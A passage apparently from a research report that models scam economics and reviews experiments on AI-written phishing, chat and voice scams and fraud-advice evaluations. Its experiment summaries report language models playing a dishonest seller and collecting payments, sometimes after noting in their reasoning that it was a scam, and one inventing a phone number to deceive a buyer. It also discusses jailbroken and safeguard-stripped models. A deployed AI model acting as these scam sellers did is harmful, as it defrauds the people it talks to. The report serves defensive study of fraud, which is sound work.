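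Prices are another way to find the scarce stage. Sellers on criminal forums offered bank logins for 5% or less of the money in the accounts, which suggests that most of the value lay in emptying them. This evidence is limited, though, because nobody had observed whether the advertised sales took place, and Florêncio and Herley had themselves offered another explanation in an earlier paper. They attributed the low prices to the number of cheats on these forums, since buyers who expect to be cheated won't pay much even for a good login.

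In *Phishing and Money Mules* (2016, first published in 2010), Florêncio and Herley also concluded from phishers' choice of targets that the difficulty lay in getting money out. They noted that 40% of phishing sites in 2007 imitated PayPal, whose business was helping strangers pay each other. The four largest US investment firms managed far more money but together accounted for less than 1% of attacks. Stronger login security doesn't explain why phishers avoided the investment firm Fidelity, which required only a username and password, while PayPal offered its customers more protection. PayPal's popularity may explain part of the gap, since an email sent to random people is more likely to reach a PayPal customer.

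They inferred that a small reduction in stolen accounts would not reduce fraud at all. By the same logic, if AI-written phishing emails produced more stolen passwords, most would join an unused stockpile. AI could help thieves much more with recruiting mules, even if it were only slightly better at it than people are.

Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, simulated a scam campaign with 50 mule accounts and no way to replace them. Some of the scammer's targets were AI agents posing as victims to discover the account details, and the scammer had to retire each account they exposed. When the scammer contacted eight times as many people a day, the campaign ran out of accounts about eight times sooner, after roughly the same number of conversations and with the same earnings from each. Cutting the cost of conversation by a factor of eight raised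 earnings per conversation by 37%, but the campaign ended after 543 conversations instead of 758, so total earnings hardly changed. These results depend on the assumption that the pool of accounts is fixed. A real gang recruits new mules, and its rate of recruitment would then limit how much it steals in a month.

That limit may be much looser today. Florêncio and Herley confined their argument to stolen passwords and US consumer accounts. In a romance or investment scam, victims send the money themselves, and banks are less likely to refund it. Satyam and colleagues cite a US Senate investigation that found the three largest banks behind the payment service Zelle reimbursed victims of such scams only 12% of the time in 2023. The offender still has to hide where the money went but has less need for someone to make the payment irreversible. If the victim pays in cryptocurrency, the offender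 may not need a mule's bank account at all. An estimator therefore needs a current figure for cash-out capacity in the type of fraud being studied, rather than the ratios from 2010.

A shortage can also occur at other stages. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed links from three months of spam and made more than 100 purchases from the sites they found. A handful of banks processed the card payments for 95% of the medicines, replica goods and software that the spam advertised. In the scam compounds, senior operators' time may be the scarce resource. Higher profits can ease any of these shortages, because a gang that earns more can offer mules a better commission or train more specialists. Capacity is therefore closer to fixed over a few months than over several years.

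### Why scammers don't pursue everyone

The gang with 1,000 persuaded victims had to find them first, and most people it talked to would never pay. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) models how a scammer should choose whom to talk to. The model applies to any scam in which the first message is nearly free to send but each reply leads to a time-consuming conversation.

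Herley calls people viable if they will pay when the scammer pursues them. Among N people, a share d is viable. Pursuing a viable person brings a net gain G, and pursuing anyone else wastes a conversation that costs C. If the scammer pursues a share t of the viable people and a share f of the rest, then

**profit = N × [d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C]**

If the scammer pursues everyone, t and f both equal one, and the fraud is profitable only if d is greater than C ÷ (G + C). Suppose the gain is $2,000 and a wasted conversation costs $20. Pursuing everyone would then be profitable only if more than about one person in 100 were viable. If only one in 10,000 is viable, the scammer has to be selective.

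The scammer can't see who is viable but can rank people by how promising they look and start at the top of the list. Further down, each new victim comes with more and more wasted conversations. Profit is highest where the gain from going slightly further just equals the cost:

**rise in t ÷ rise in f = [(1 − d) ÷ d] × (C ÷ G)**

With these numbers, the right-hand side is 9,999 × 0.01, or about 100. The scammer should pursue more people only while doing so adds a share of the viable people at least 100 times as large as the share it adds of the others. Because the others are so numerous, the last victim still takes 100 wasted conversations to find, which at $20 each use up the whole $2,000 gain. If AI cuts the cost of a wasted conversation to $0.20, the required ratio falls to about 1, and the scammer can afford 10,000 wasted conversations to find the last victim.

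The number of extra victims this produces depends on how well the scammer can rank people. In one of Herley's examples, the scammer ranks a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90% of the time. Applying that example to ten million people, 1,000 of them viable, gives the following results.

| Cost of a wasted conversation | Required ratio | Victims | Wasted conversations | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
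| $20 | 100 | 52 | 2,900 | $46,000 |
| $2.20 | 11 | 340 | 130,000 | $394,000 |
| $0.20 | 1 | 818 | 1.8 million | $1.27 million |

A hundredfold fall in the cost of conversation increases the number of victims about sixteenfold and the number of wasted conversations more than 600-fold, so the scammer's total spending on wasted conversations rises. In the middle row, AI does the chatting for $0.20, but one wasted conversation in twenty still reaches a human specialist, whose time costs $40. A wasted conversation then costs $2.20 on average, and the scammer finds fewer than half as many victims as with full automation.

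These figures assume that the scammer can collect from every victim. If the scammer can cash out only 200 thefts, the number of victims rises from 52 to 200, about fourfold, no matter how little conversation costs. Cash-out wasn't a constraint at the original cost, when there were 52 victims. So even if an estimator correctly identifies the stage that limited the fraud before AI, a different stage may limit it afterward.

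### Who becomes a target when conversation is cheap

Herley used the model to explain emails about stolen millions in Nigeria, which are so absurd that only the most gullible people reply. More believable wording would attract more victims, but also many more people who waste the scammer's time by replying and never paying. Once answering those people costs almost nothing, the believable version becomes more profitable. The model therefore predicts that scammers will use more plausible stories and pursue more sceptical people, many of whom will never lose money.

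It also predicts that scammers will pursue people with less to lose. The stopping condition depends on C ÷ G, so a $20 gain with a conversation cost of $0.20 justifies the same effort as a $2,000 gain with a cost of $20. Cheaper conversations also make scams aimed at small groups more worthwhile. When viable people are rare, cutting the cost of conversation a hundredfold lowers the required ratio as much as multiplying their number by a hundred would. A story that one person in a million would believe can then justify as broad a search as a story that one in 10,000 would believe did at the old cost, though the search will find far fewer victims.

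Cheaper conversations should help poorer offenders the most, because they are the most likely to run out of money before finding a victim. In another of Herley's examples, a scammer with $10,000 pays $20 per conversation and finds one victim per thousand conversations on average. The money covers 500 conversations, which leaves a 60% chance of finding no one. At $0.20 per conversation, it covers 50,000, and that risk practically disappears.

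AI might instead make scammers better at recognising who is viable. If the scammer in the table could rank people correctly 99% of the time instead of 90%, with conversation still costing $20, the share of viable people worth pursuing would rise from about 5% to 59%. The scammer would have eleven times as many victims and waste fewer conversations for each one. Cheaper conversation should raise the number of people who report a scam approach for each person who loses money, while better screening should lower it, so this ratio could help to distinguish the two effects. Herley doubted that scammers could achieve such accuracy when victims are rare, because they need many examples of victims to learn from. Cheap conversation might help them collect those examples.

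The Nigerian emails may not show that scammers deliberately screen for gullibility. Herley showed that 51% of the scam emails on one website mentioned Nigeria, but not that those emails made more money than others. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* suggests that inexperienced scammers may simply be copying a familiar format, and that a small number of emails that don't mention Nigeria may be more profitable.

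The evidence is better for the underlying idea that scammers ration their conversations. Workers in the compounds told Gressel and colleagues that they had to find out a target's age, job, family background and investment experience within the first few conversations, after which the team decided whether to continue. They dropped people who seemed too poor or too hard to manipulate because building trust took so much labour. If scammers relaxed these rules, it would be an early sign that cheaper conversation is changing whom they target. Likewise, in the simulation by Satyam and colleagues, the scammer stopped abandoning suspicious contacts altogether when conversation became four times cheaper.

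### When more messages mean more alarms

Herley's scammer can send any number of first messages without making the later ones less likely to work. That assumption fails if recipients warn each other. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, modelled a phishing campaign against a single organisation, in which one report lets the security team find and remove all the messages. If each message has a chance c of fooling its recipient and a chance a of raising an alert, then the chance that n messages fool somebody without raising any alert is

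**[1 − (1 − c)ⁿ] × (1 − a)ⁿ**

As the attacker sends more messages, the first part rises and the second falls, so there is a best number to send. Lohn and Jackson compared three cases, using illustrative inputs based loosely on industry figures.

| Case | Message fools its recipient | Recipient reports it | Software flags it | Best number of messages | Chance of undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
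| No AI | 3% | 1.5% | 1% | 26 | 28% |
| AI writes like a skilled human | 30% | 0.5% | 1% | 9 | 84% |
| Detection software improves too | 30% | 0.5% | 25% | 2 | 28% |

Most of the jump to 84% comes from persuading more recipients, since the chance would still reach 77% at the original reporting rate. Lowering the cost of messages doesn't help the attacker here unless the messages are also better. An attacker who used AI to send 260 ordinary messages instead of 26 would almost certainly set off an alert, and the chance of undetected success would fall from 28% to about 0.1%.

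In this model, an attack succeeds when the attacker gets into an organisation's systems, even if no money is stolen. Lohn and Jackson also treat each message as independent, although a filter that recognises one message from a campaign will often recognise the rest. If that is right, extra messages add less risk than the formula implies.

The limit applies to each organisation separately, so an attacker who can't gain by sending more messages to one company can still use AI to write a few good ones to each of a thousand companies. Lohn and Jackson expect that organisations once too obscure to attract a skilled attacker could then receive the tailored messages that used to go only to prominent ones. Scams against individuals probably face a weaker limit, because someone who recognises a scam and deletes the message doesn't protect the next person on the list. Reporting the scam to the platform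 or phone company helps only if that gets the scammer's account closed before the next person replies.

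## Measuring what AI changes at each stage

Estimating the increase in fraud requires the cost, pass rate and capacity of each stage, with and without AI. Since 2024, researchers have run experiments on several stages, mostly contact and persuasion. They can't ethically steal from people, so they measure outcomes that precede a loss, such as a click on a link, a disclosed password or a stated willingness to comply.

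### Phishing emails

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, emailed 101 people they had recruited around universities for what looked like a study of targeted marketing. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. The first got an ordinary spam message, and the second got one written by human phishing experts. The third got a personal email written by an AI tool, which had searched the web for information about each person and built a profile. The fourth got emails from the same tool that a researcher had checked and sometimes corrected. The researchers counted how many people clicked on the link, then estimated what an offender would earn.

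| Email | Clicked | Human time per email | Other cost per email | Hourly profit, US wage | Hourly profit, Russian wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% | 15 min | $0.01 | −$33.10 | −$4.00 |
| Human expert | 54% | 30 min | $0.01 | −$31.10 | −$2.00 |
| AI alone | 54% | 1 min | $0.05 | $65.70 | $94.80 |
| AI with human checks | 56% | 4 min 24 s | $0.05 | $7.40 | $36.50 |

Profit here is what remains after subtracting the average wage the offender could have earned in the same hour, so a negative figure means ordinary work pays better.

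The AI matched the experts' click rate, but with only about 25 people in each group, the true rates could differ by up to about 28 percentage points in either direction. The evidence on time is clearer. Doing the tool's work by hand for four people took the researchers about 34 minutes per person, including 23 for research and 10 for writing. The tool did it for about four cents.

The profit figures are much weaker than the time figures. The experts wrote a single email, an invitation to join a research project, and the researchers sent it to everyone in that group. But the profit table counts 30 minutes of work for every recipient. If those 30 minutes are divided among 25 recipients, the work comes to 1.2 minutes each, and the experts' profit at the Russian wage rises from −$2 to about $81 an hour, not far below the AI's. Heiding and colleagues argue that one email wouldn't suit a larger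 and more varied group. That is plausible, but it means the AI's advantage depends on how much the targets differ.

The researchers also had no data on how many clicks lead to money, so they borrowed the rates at which visitors to legitimate websites become customers. They used 2.35% for the figures above and 0.6% and 7.9% as low and high cases. They took the value of each success, $136, from an industry estimate. At the low rate, even the AI emails lose $11 an hour at the US wage. The researchers acknowledge leaving out the time needed to turn a click into money, which makes all their profit estimates too high.

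This omission favours AI, because the less time an email takes, the more any later work matters. If every click led to ten minutes of human work, then at the Russian wage the AI's profit would fall from about $95 an hour to about $10, while the experts' profit would hardly change. Since the most profitable row could be wrong by a factor of ten, these profits are too unreliable to use in an estimate until the later stages are measured. The trial is best used only for the time it takes to research a person and write to them.

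Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the tool also takes 260 hours of an engineer's time, which costs $16,120. At the Russian wage, an offender would recover this cost after emailing about 2,900 people in the high case, 10,000 in the middle case and 54,000 in the low case. The cost is a small barrier for a syndicate but a significant one for lone beginners, unless they can buy the tool ready-made.

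*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked on a link. Each volunteer received one to three emails, so the rate per email was 4.5% (12 clicks from 268 emails). Multiplying the number of emails by 11% would give more than twice the actual number of clicks.

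Nobody in this trial received a human-written email, so it measures how often AI phishing works on this group but not whether AI made it work better. The volunteers may also have been warier than usual because they knew the study was about emails and received several within a few days. Even so, the gap between the 4.5% click rate here and the 54% in the earlier trial is a reason not to apply a click rate from one setting to another. A student invited to join a research project in their own field has good reason to click, whoever wrote the email.

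### Conversations by text

Romance and investment scams need weeks of conversation rather than a single click. The closest anyone has come to testing that stage is the week-long trial by Gressel and colleagues, in which 46% of participants installed an app at the AI's request and 18% at the human's. Participants also reported more trust in the AI, especially emotional trust, and one called its company "almost addictive". They sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages.

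This is good evidence that a chatbot can keep a friendly conversation going for a week without a human operator, but weaker evidence that AI converts more victims than human scammers do. With 22 participants, the two percentages represent about ten people and four. The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and chatted as part of their normal duties. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and far stronger motives. The two partners also recommended different apps, the AI a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, so some of the gap could reflect which app people preferred. Participants had also agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the study leaves out the early stage when many real targets stop replying.

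In the four-factor identity, the trial is therefore more informative about attempts per offender than about the success rate. If workers no longer have to type, the same payroll can sustain many more conversations. Few compounds had reached this stage when Gressel and colleagues interviewed insiders. Fewer than 35% of the insiders asked about AI described trials in which one worker used it to answer several victims at once.

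In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) tested whether current models will run a scam from the first message to the payment. In this familiar online marketplace scam, a seller offers free furniture, asks for a delivery fee of $70 or $35 in advance and never delivers. Squire asked ten models in plain language to play the seller, without any trick to get around their safeguards. The same model played the buyer, with one of four personalities ranging from credulous to guarded. Each model had 30 conversations with each type of buyer, and Squire scored all 1,200 by what happened to the buyer's money.

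The buyer paid in advance in 737 conversations, or 61%. Eight of the ten models played the seller almost every time. Grok 4.7 refused all 120 of its conversations, and Meta's Muse warned the buyer in nearly half. Claude Opus 5.5 rarely refused but usually changed the deal so that the buyer owed nothing until the furniture arrived. Counting refusals would have missed this, which is a good reason to score the payment. In 133 conversations, the seller model wrote in its reasoning or messages that the deal might be a scam and took the payment anyway.

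The 61% can't be used as a success rate in the identity because the buyers were language models instructed to want the furniture and be willing to pay for delivery. Squire warns against comparing them with people. Guarded buyers paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the seller played along, and some of those payments depended on the rules of the test. Moonshot's Kimi K3 invented a phone number for a guarded buyer 16 times and was paid every time, but the rules didn't allow buyers to call the number to check it.

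A scammer needs only one willing model, and several of the ten tested were willing, so the average across all ten is the wrong measure of willingness. The test does give a useful figure for cost. Running both sides of every conversation cost $18.12, or about 2.5 cents per payment, and four of the cheaper models cost less than half a cent per payment.

Suppose a human needs five minutes for such a chat and accepts the Russian wage of $5.47 an hour that Heiding and colleagues used. Each chat then costs 46 cents. If a victim pays $50 on average, the human breaks even when one chat in 110 ends in payment, while an AI model that costs half a cent per chat breaks even at one in 10,000. In Herley's model, this is how cheaper conversation makes less promising targets worth pursuing.

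However, Squire left out the costs of marketplace accounts, listings and moving the money. Gressel and colleagues report that compounds often pay $70 to $100 for an identity to set up a social media profile. If an $80 account survives 100 chats before the platform closes it, each chat costs another 80 cents. The human then breaks even if one chat in 40 leads to a payment, and the AI if one in 62 does. AI has cut the cost of the chat itself by 99% but the total cost by only about a third. In this example, an estimator would learn more from data on how long accounts survive than from another fall in model prices.

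### Voice calls

Phone scams have always needed one caller for each conversation, so automation could change them more than it changes email. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes ViKing, a voice phishing ("vishing") system that connected a language model to speech software and a phone line. Its developers recruited 240 people online to play a company secretary and gave them invented company data. Each person took three calls from the system, one of which was an attempt to get confidential information.

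Overall, 52% disclosed the information. The rate was 77% among those told only to be professional and 33% among those given the strongest warnings about phone fraud. The trial had no human callers for comparison, so it can't show whether AI changed the success rate, and people playing a role lose nothing by giving away invented data. The effect of the warnings is more informative, because the researchers compared groups that differed mainly in what they had been told. The strongest warnings cut the disclosure rate by more than half, which raised the cost per success from $0.50 to $1.16.

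Each scam call cost about 39 cents and lasted 109 seconds on average, or nearly $13 per hour of talk. That was roughly a third of the average US wage but more than twice the average Russian wage. Synthetic speech made up 72% of the cost. At 2024 prices, an AI caller could undercut an American call centre but not necessarily one in a poorer country. This comparison understates the cost of human callers, who also have to be paid between calls.

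The largest voice experiment, *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Verdun and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 4,100 US adults. According to the team's summary, *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, each participant heard a recording or read a transcript of one call, made with one of six AI voice systems or by a human. The calls covered five scenarios, from a bank card problem to a relative in distress. Overall, 16.5% said they would comply or weren't sure. The highest figure was 36%, for a cloned voice posing as a sister in trouble. The best AI voices did about as well as human ones.

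The large sample makes this a better comparison of voices than the earlier trials, but what people say about a recording may differ from what they do on a live call. The 16.5% also includes people who were undecided. Multiplying it by a number of calls would therefore not give a reliable number of victims. The most important result for the model is that humans and AI performed about equally well, which suggests that the gain from automating calls comes from lowering their cost.

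The team's cost figures are less dramatic than the title suggests. At US wages, a human caller loses $27 an hour. Three of the AI systems also lose money, and the other three make between $1 and $3 an hour. If the team used the same US wage as in the email study, $34.55, the human caller brings in about $7.50 an hour before wages. Someone willing to work for $5.47 an hour would then make about $2 an hour on top of that wage, much the same as the profitable AI systems.

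According to the summary, a profitable system would need 226 to 655 days of non-stop calling to repay its $16,120 development cost. This assumes one call at a time. A system that makes 100 calls at once would repay the cost in two to seven days, if the scammer has enough numbers to ring and phone companies don't block the calls. A profit of $2 an hour, though trivial for a person, is substantial when software can run thousands of copies, so for voice scams the limit on parallel calls matters more than the hourly profit.

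Several studies instead test whether people can recognise an AI voice. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people 16 short scam-call openings, half of them AI-generated. The participants identified the source correctly only 37.5% of the time. Participants in the large survey identified AI voices 70% of the time but recognised human callers as human less than half the time, which looks more like general suspicion than an ability to tell the voices apart.

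Neither result can be used directly to estimate losses, because people can know that a caller is a machine and still do what it asks. After the ViKing calls, 82% of participants said they had realised immediately or within a few exchanges that they were talking to an AI, yet more than half of all participants had disclosed the information. In the large survey, the best predictor of compliance was how persuasive people found the caller, whether or not they believed it was human.

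### Advice on how to commit fraud

The experiments described so far gave AI part of a scammer's work. Mai and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, instead tested whether a chatbot gives a would-be fraudster useful information. They wrote questions for three crimes (romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive and identity theft) and three kinds of offender (a non-technical individual, a technical individual and an organised group). Each test was a fixed sequence of twelve questions, two for each stage of the team's crime script. Some sequences stated the criminal purpose and others disguised it. The team ran 1,674 sequences on fourteen models in various settings, which produced 20,088 responses for grading.

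Another language model, GPT-4.1, graded every response on two six-point scales that the team had developed with law enforcement experts. Its grades agreed fairly well with human experts' grades. The first scale, "actionability", measures how usable the material is.

| Grade | Usable material | Information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refusal or no response | Refusal or no response |
| 2 | Generic information | No better than a basic web search |
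| 3 | Draft that needs more work | Better organised than manual research |
| 4 | Ready to use | Detailed guidance, including how to fix problems |
| 5–6 | Tool that carries out tasks, with more or less human direction | New or hard-to-find insight |

88.5% of responses got one of the two lowest grades for usable material. Only 5.6% got grade four or above, compared with 22.5% for the two models altered to remove their safeguards. For information, 67.5% of all responses got one of the two lowest grades, and 10.7% of the altered models' responses got grade four or above.

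The choice of model and the wording of the question had the largest effects. Disguising the question's purpose raised the average grade by 0.86 points for usable material and 1.20 points for information. The offender's apparent skill made almost no difference. Newer and larger models didn't score consistently higher, and the most usable answers came from an altered version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by the standards of the time. The scores therefore reflect a model's tendency to answer at least as much as its knowledge.

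The AI Security Institute's plain-language summary, *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, reports that the ready-to-use answers came almost entirely from open-weight models with weakened or removed safeguards. But the two altered models can't account for most of those answers, because they made up only two of the thirty or so combinations of model and setting in the study. If every combination got the same questions, the altered models produced about a quarter of the high-scoring answers, and the other models produced high-scoring answers about 4.4% of the time. Removing safeguards would then be associated with a roughly fivefold increase in the rate of high-scoring answers, though the altered models also differed from the others in size and developer.

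The finding of minimal uplift depends on experts' judgement of what a web search would turn up, because nobody ran the same questions through a search engine. The experts still judged about a third of the responses to be at least better organised than manual research, which could save a beginner time without revealing anything secret. The team also used only simple methods to get round safeguards and asked a fixed set of questions, so it couldn't follow up on a promising answer as a person would.

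The evaluation covered only text, not cloned voices, altered video or forged documents. The Institute notes that AI-generated images, audio and video may give different levels of uplift. This gap is especially serious for identity theft, where an offender may need a convincing face or document more than advice.

The models are also old. The Institute's evaluation, published in February 2026, covered models from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4. By November, Squire was testing Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1. Newer models don't necessarily give more criminal advice, since safeguards mattered more than capability in the Institute's results. The findings at the top of the scale are the most outdated. Mai and colleagues saw very few grades of five or six, which they attributed to models being unable to carry out tasks on their own. Squire's sellers negotiated and collected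 a simulated payment without human help, usually within three or four turns. The phishing and romance trials used even older models, so their costs and click rates are also out of date.

### Little new information but much less labour

The Institute found that AI gave fraudsters little help, while the email and chat experiments suggest that it saves them a lot of labour. Most of this conflict disappears when the two findings go into different terms of the model. An offender needs information mainly at the start and can reuse it, but has to do the work of conversation again with each new target.

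If a gang spends 200 hours on planning and training and 10,000 hours talking to targets, using AI to halve the preparation time saves about 1% of its total hours, while halving the conversation time saves 49%. For a beginner who spends 200 hours preparing and gives up after 50 hours of fruitless conversation, the same changes save 40% and 10%. Better information, like other savings on setup, should mostly bring in newcomers. A compound that already trains its workers from detailed playbooks has little use for a chatbot's advice on how to run a scam.

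Safeguards also seem to work better against requests for advice than against requests for labour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the least usable material of any model that Mai and colleagues tested. In Squire's test, its successor Claude Sonnet 5.5 played the dishonest seller in all 120 conversations and took a payment in 78. The comparison is imperfect because the versions and tasks differ, but Sonnet 5.5 probably complied because the task looked like ordinary selling.

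Some disagreement remains about how much money the saved hours are worth. Researchers timed educated people doing careful work and valued their time at ordinary wages. Those wages may suit a lone fraudster in a rich country, but they overstate the saving for a scam compound that uses captive workers. An estimator should therefore enter the hours saved, which come from an experiment, separately from the cost of an hour, which depends on who is committing the fraud.

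Without a search-engine comparison, the Institute's finding also can't set a firm upper limit on informational help. It supports a small effect on established groups but leaves a wide range of possible effects on beginners.

### Blocking, payment and cash-out

Several trials were designed so that filters wouldn't block their messages. In the email study, Heiding and colleagues found that many email programs rejected their spam message, so they toned it down until every program they tried let it through. Their click rates therefore apply only to emails that arrive. An estimator has to multiply these rates by the share of emails that get past filters, and none of these studies compared that share for AI-written and human-written messages. Heiding and Lermen argue that AI defeats filters that look for known wording, because it can write every email differently. This is reasonable, but filters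 also block known senders, as they did with Storm's hijacked computers.

AI can also help to block fraud. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge 363 phishing emails, and it identified 97% of them as suspicious. It raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%, which no email provider could accept. The result therefore doesn't show that a provider could block 97% of phishing emails.

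Romance scams are harder to recognise because the early conversations contain nothing illegal. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long romance scam conversations and ran them through three moderation tools that developers use to screen chatbots. None of the tools correctly flagged any of the conversations, although one, Llama Guard 3, caught 98% of simulated tax scams. The romance conversations were artificial and stopped before any request for money, but the results suggest that an AI provider's filters will stop few romance scams at the stage that takes the most labour, so most of the blocking would have to happen elsewhere. One of the older volunteers who clicked in the California trial, a retired doctor of 85, told the researchers that he had recently come close to losing money in a real scam, but his bank had declined the transaction.

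In a 2024 experiment that reached the payment stage, Fang, Bowman and Kang built voice agents that could operate websites during a scam call. Biometric Update's *Is deepfake detection software ready for voice-enabled AI agents?* reports that the agents completed 36% of the scripted scams, with rates of 20% to 60% depending on the type. The bank transfer took 26 actions, and the researchers confirmed that money had moved. The experiment shows that software can carry out the steps of a payment, but not how often a bank would stop such transfers from real victims or how much those victims would send.

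None of these experiments measured the take. Squire fixed the fee in advance, Heiding and colleagues used an average from another source, and the other trials involved no payment by a victim. AI could raise the take by persuading victims to pay more over long conversations, or lower it by making conversation cheap enough for fraudsters to pursue people with less money to lose.

No experiment here tested cash-out, so an estimator can't tell from experiments whether a shortage of money mules would cancel out a gain in persuasion, or whether AI would ease the shortage. Gressel and colleagues expect senior specialists to keep handling the final extraction of money as AI takes over the earlier conversations, but they base this forecast on interviews.

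| Stage | What researchers have measured | What nobody has measured in these studies |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Cost: 88.5% of chatbot answers were refusals or generic (Mai and colleagues) | Time saved compared with a search engine |
| Finding targets | Time: 23 minutes of research per person by hand, cents with AI (Heiding and colleagues, emails) | Whether AI finds people who are more likely to pay |
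| False identity | Realism: listeners often mistake AI voices for human ones (Bhatti and colleagues) | Cost and survival of accounts, with and without AI |
| Contact and persuasion | Pass rate: clicks, app installs, disclosures and stated intentions. Cost: from under a cent per chat (Squire) to 39 cents per call (ViKing) | Payments by real people, and a comparison with working scammers |
| Payment | Feasibility: test transfers by voice agents (Biometric Update) | Take per victim, and the blocking rate at banks |
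| Cash-out | Nothing | Cost, capacity, blocking rate, and AI's effect on recruiting money mules |

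## How much crime rose when earlier technologies made it cheaper

Earlier technologies that made a crime cheaper or easier provide the best evidence of how many more scams offenders will attempt, and how much more money they will steal, once AI makes scams cheaper or more effective. Experiments can't show either of these.

A past case is most useful when researchers can date the fall in cost, measure the crime before and after, compare it with something the technology didn't affect, and find out how defenders responded. The defenders' response is easy to overlook, but it can hide the technology's effect. If a government redesigns its banknotes just as printers get cheaper, a small rise in counterfeiting could mean that printers helped counterfeiters very little, or that they helped a lot and the new notes prevented most of the extra counterfeiting. None of the cases below meets all four conditions.

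### Banknotes and colour printers

Counterfeiters once needed a printing press and the skill to run it. In the mid-1990s, scanners and colour printers made usable fakes much cheaper to produce. Quercioli and Smith (2015) studied this change in *The Economics of Counterfeiting*, using mostly US Secret Service records. These covered 8.5 million "passed" notes, which are fakes that someone had accepted, and 5.6 million notes the authorities seized before they circulated. The table gives the share of passed notes that were made digitally, excluding fakes from Colombia.

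| Note | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 25% | 31% | 81% | 85% | 98% |
| $20 | 14% | 30% | 64% | 88% | 99% |
| $100 | 12% | 15% | 35% | 53% | 55% |

Total counterfeiting rose much less than digital counterfeiting. Relative to the cash in circulation, passed counterfeit notes were only about a third more common in 2007 than in 1990, so digital printing had mostly replaced older methods. A count of only digital $20 fakes would have shown a sevenfold rise between 1995 and 2004 even if the total hadn't changed. Treating all AI-involved fraud as uplift would be the same mistake, because some of it may have replaced fraud committed by other methods.

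The US public lost $80 million to counterfeit money in 2011, more than twice as much as in 2003. But almost 98% of the fake $20 bills passed in 2003 were already digitally printed, so the switch to digital printing can't explain the later increase by itself. Better printers or more cash in circulation may have contributed.

In Quercioli and Smith's model, counterfeiters choose how good a fake to make, and everyone else chooses how carefully to check the notes they receive. A counterfeiter's expected profit is

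**share of fakes that pass × number printed × face value − production cost − expected penalty**

New counterfeiters enter as long as they expect a profit. When production gets cheaper, the number of fakes rises, but people also check more carefully because they are more likely to receive one. Counterfeiters then have to spend part of their saving on making better fakes. The model also predicts little counterfeiting of the smallest notes, which aren't worth faking, or of the largest, which people examine closely. Relative to the number of genuine notes in circulation, counterfeit €500 notes were indeed passed less than a tenth as often as counterfeit €200 notes.

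The model is less able to explain why the authorities seized about 90% of counterfeit money before it circulated in 1970–1985, but only about 20% in 2000–2007. If counterfeiters make no profit on average, the share of fakes that pass must equal the cost of each fake, including the expected penalty, divided by its face value. A rise in that share from about 10% to about 80% would mean that fakes became more expensive while printers got cheaper. This could happen in the model if counterfeiters spent far more on quality, but digital fakes were generally of lower quality. More likely, people with home printers made small batches and left few stockpiles for police to find, whereas the model assumes a fixed batch size.

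In a reverse case, Canada made counterfeiting more expensive between 1970 and 1976 by introducing multicoloured notes that required rare printing technology to copy. Counterfeit notes passed to the public became 93% to 99% less common, depending on the denomination, although the effect was temporary. These figures probably exaggerate the effect because they start from the worst year for each denomination. The colours also made fakes easier to spot, so the higher cost of copying doesn't explain the whole drop.

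The public's losses were also a small part of the total cost of counterfeiting. Quercioli and Smith suggest that US agencies may have been spending about $1.5 billion a year to prevent it, roughly 19 times what the public lost in 2011.

### Spam and robocalls

Email and networks of hijacked computers like Storm made it almost free to contact strangers. By 2012 spammers were sending about 100 billion messages a day, according to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012). Yet Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in only about $200 million a year worldwide. That is roughly $5.50 per million messages, close to the approximately $7.90 that Storm's pharmacy campaign would have earned. Rao and Reiley based their estimate on infiltration studies like the one behind the Storm figure, so the two figures are not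 independent evidence.

"The Economics of Spam" estimates that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, about 100 times the spammers' revenue. The four-factor identity counts only the money that offenders obtain, so it would miss nearly all of this harm. Anyone who wants to include defence costs and wasted time has to add them separately.

Spammers and email providers kept adapting to each other. When filters began detecting certain words, spammers misspelled them. When providers made people solve a visual puzzle (a CAPTCHA) to open an account, spammers paid workers to solve the puzzles. As this work moved to countries with lower wages, its price fell from nearly $10 per thousand puzzles in 2007 to $1 in 2009. This is the most precisely dated fall in spammers' costs, but it affected only one small input, and nobody has isolated its effect on the amount of spam. By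 2011, Yahoo was closing about half of its new email accounts within roughly a week.

The clearest before-and-after evidence comes from a case where spammers' costs rose. In March 2011, Microsoft and its partners shut down Rustock, a network of over a million hijacked computers, and global spam fell by a third. Over the longer term, spam fell from about 85% of email in 2009 to roughly 45%, according to EmailCloud's *The Economics of Spam*. If those figures are right, the number of spam messages for every genuine one fell from nearly six to less than one.

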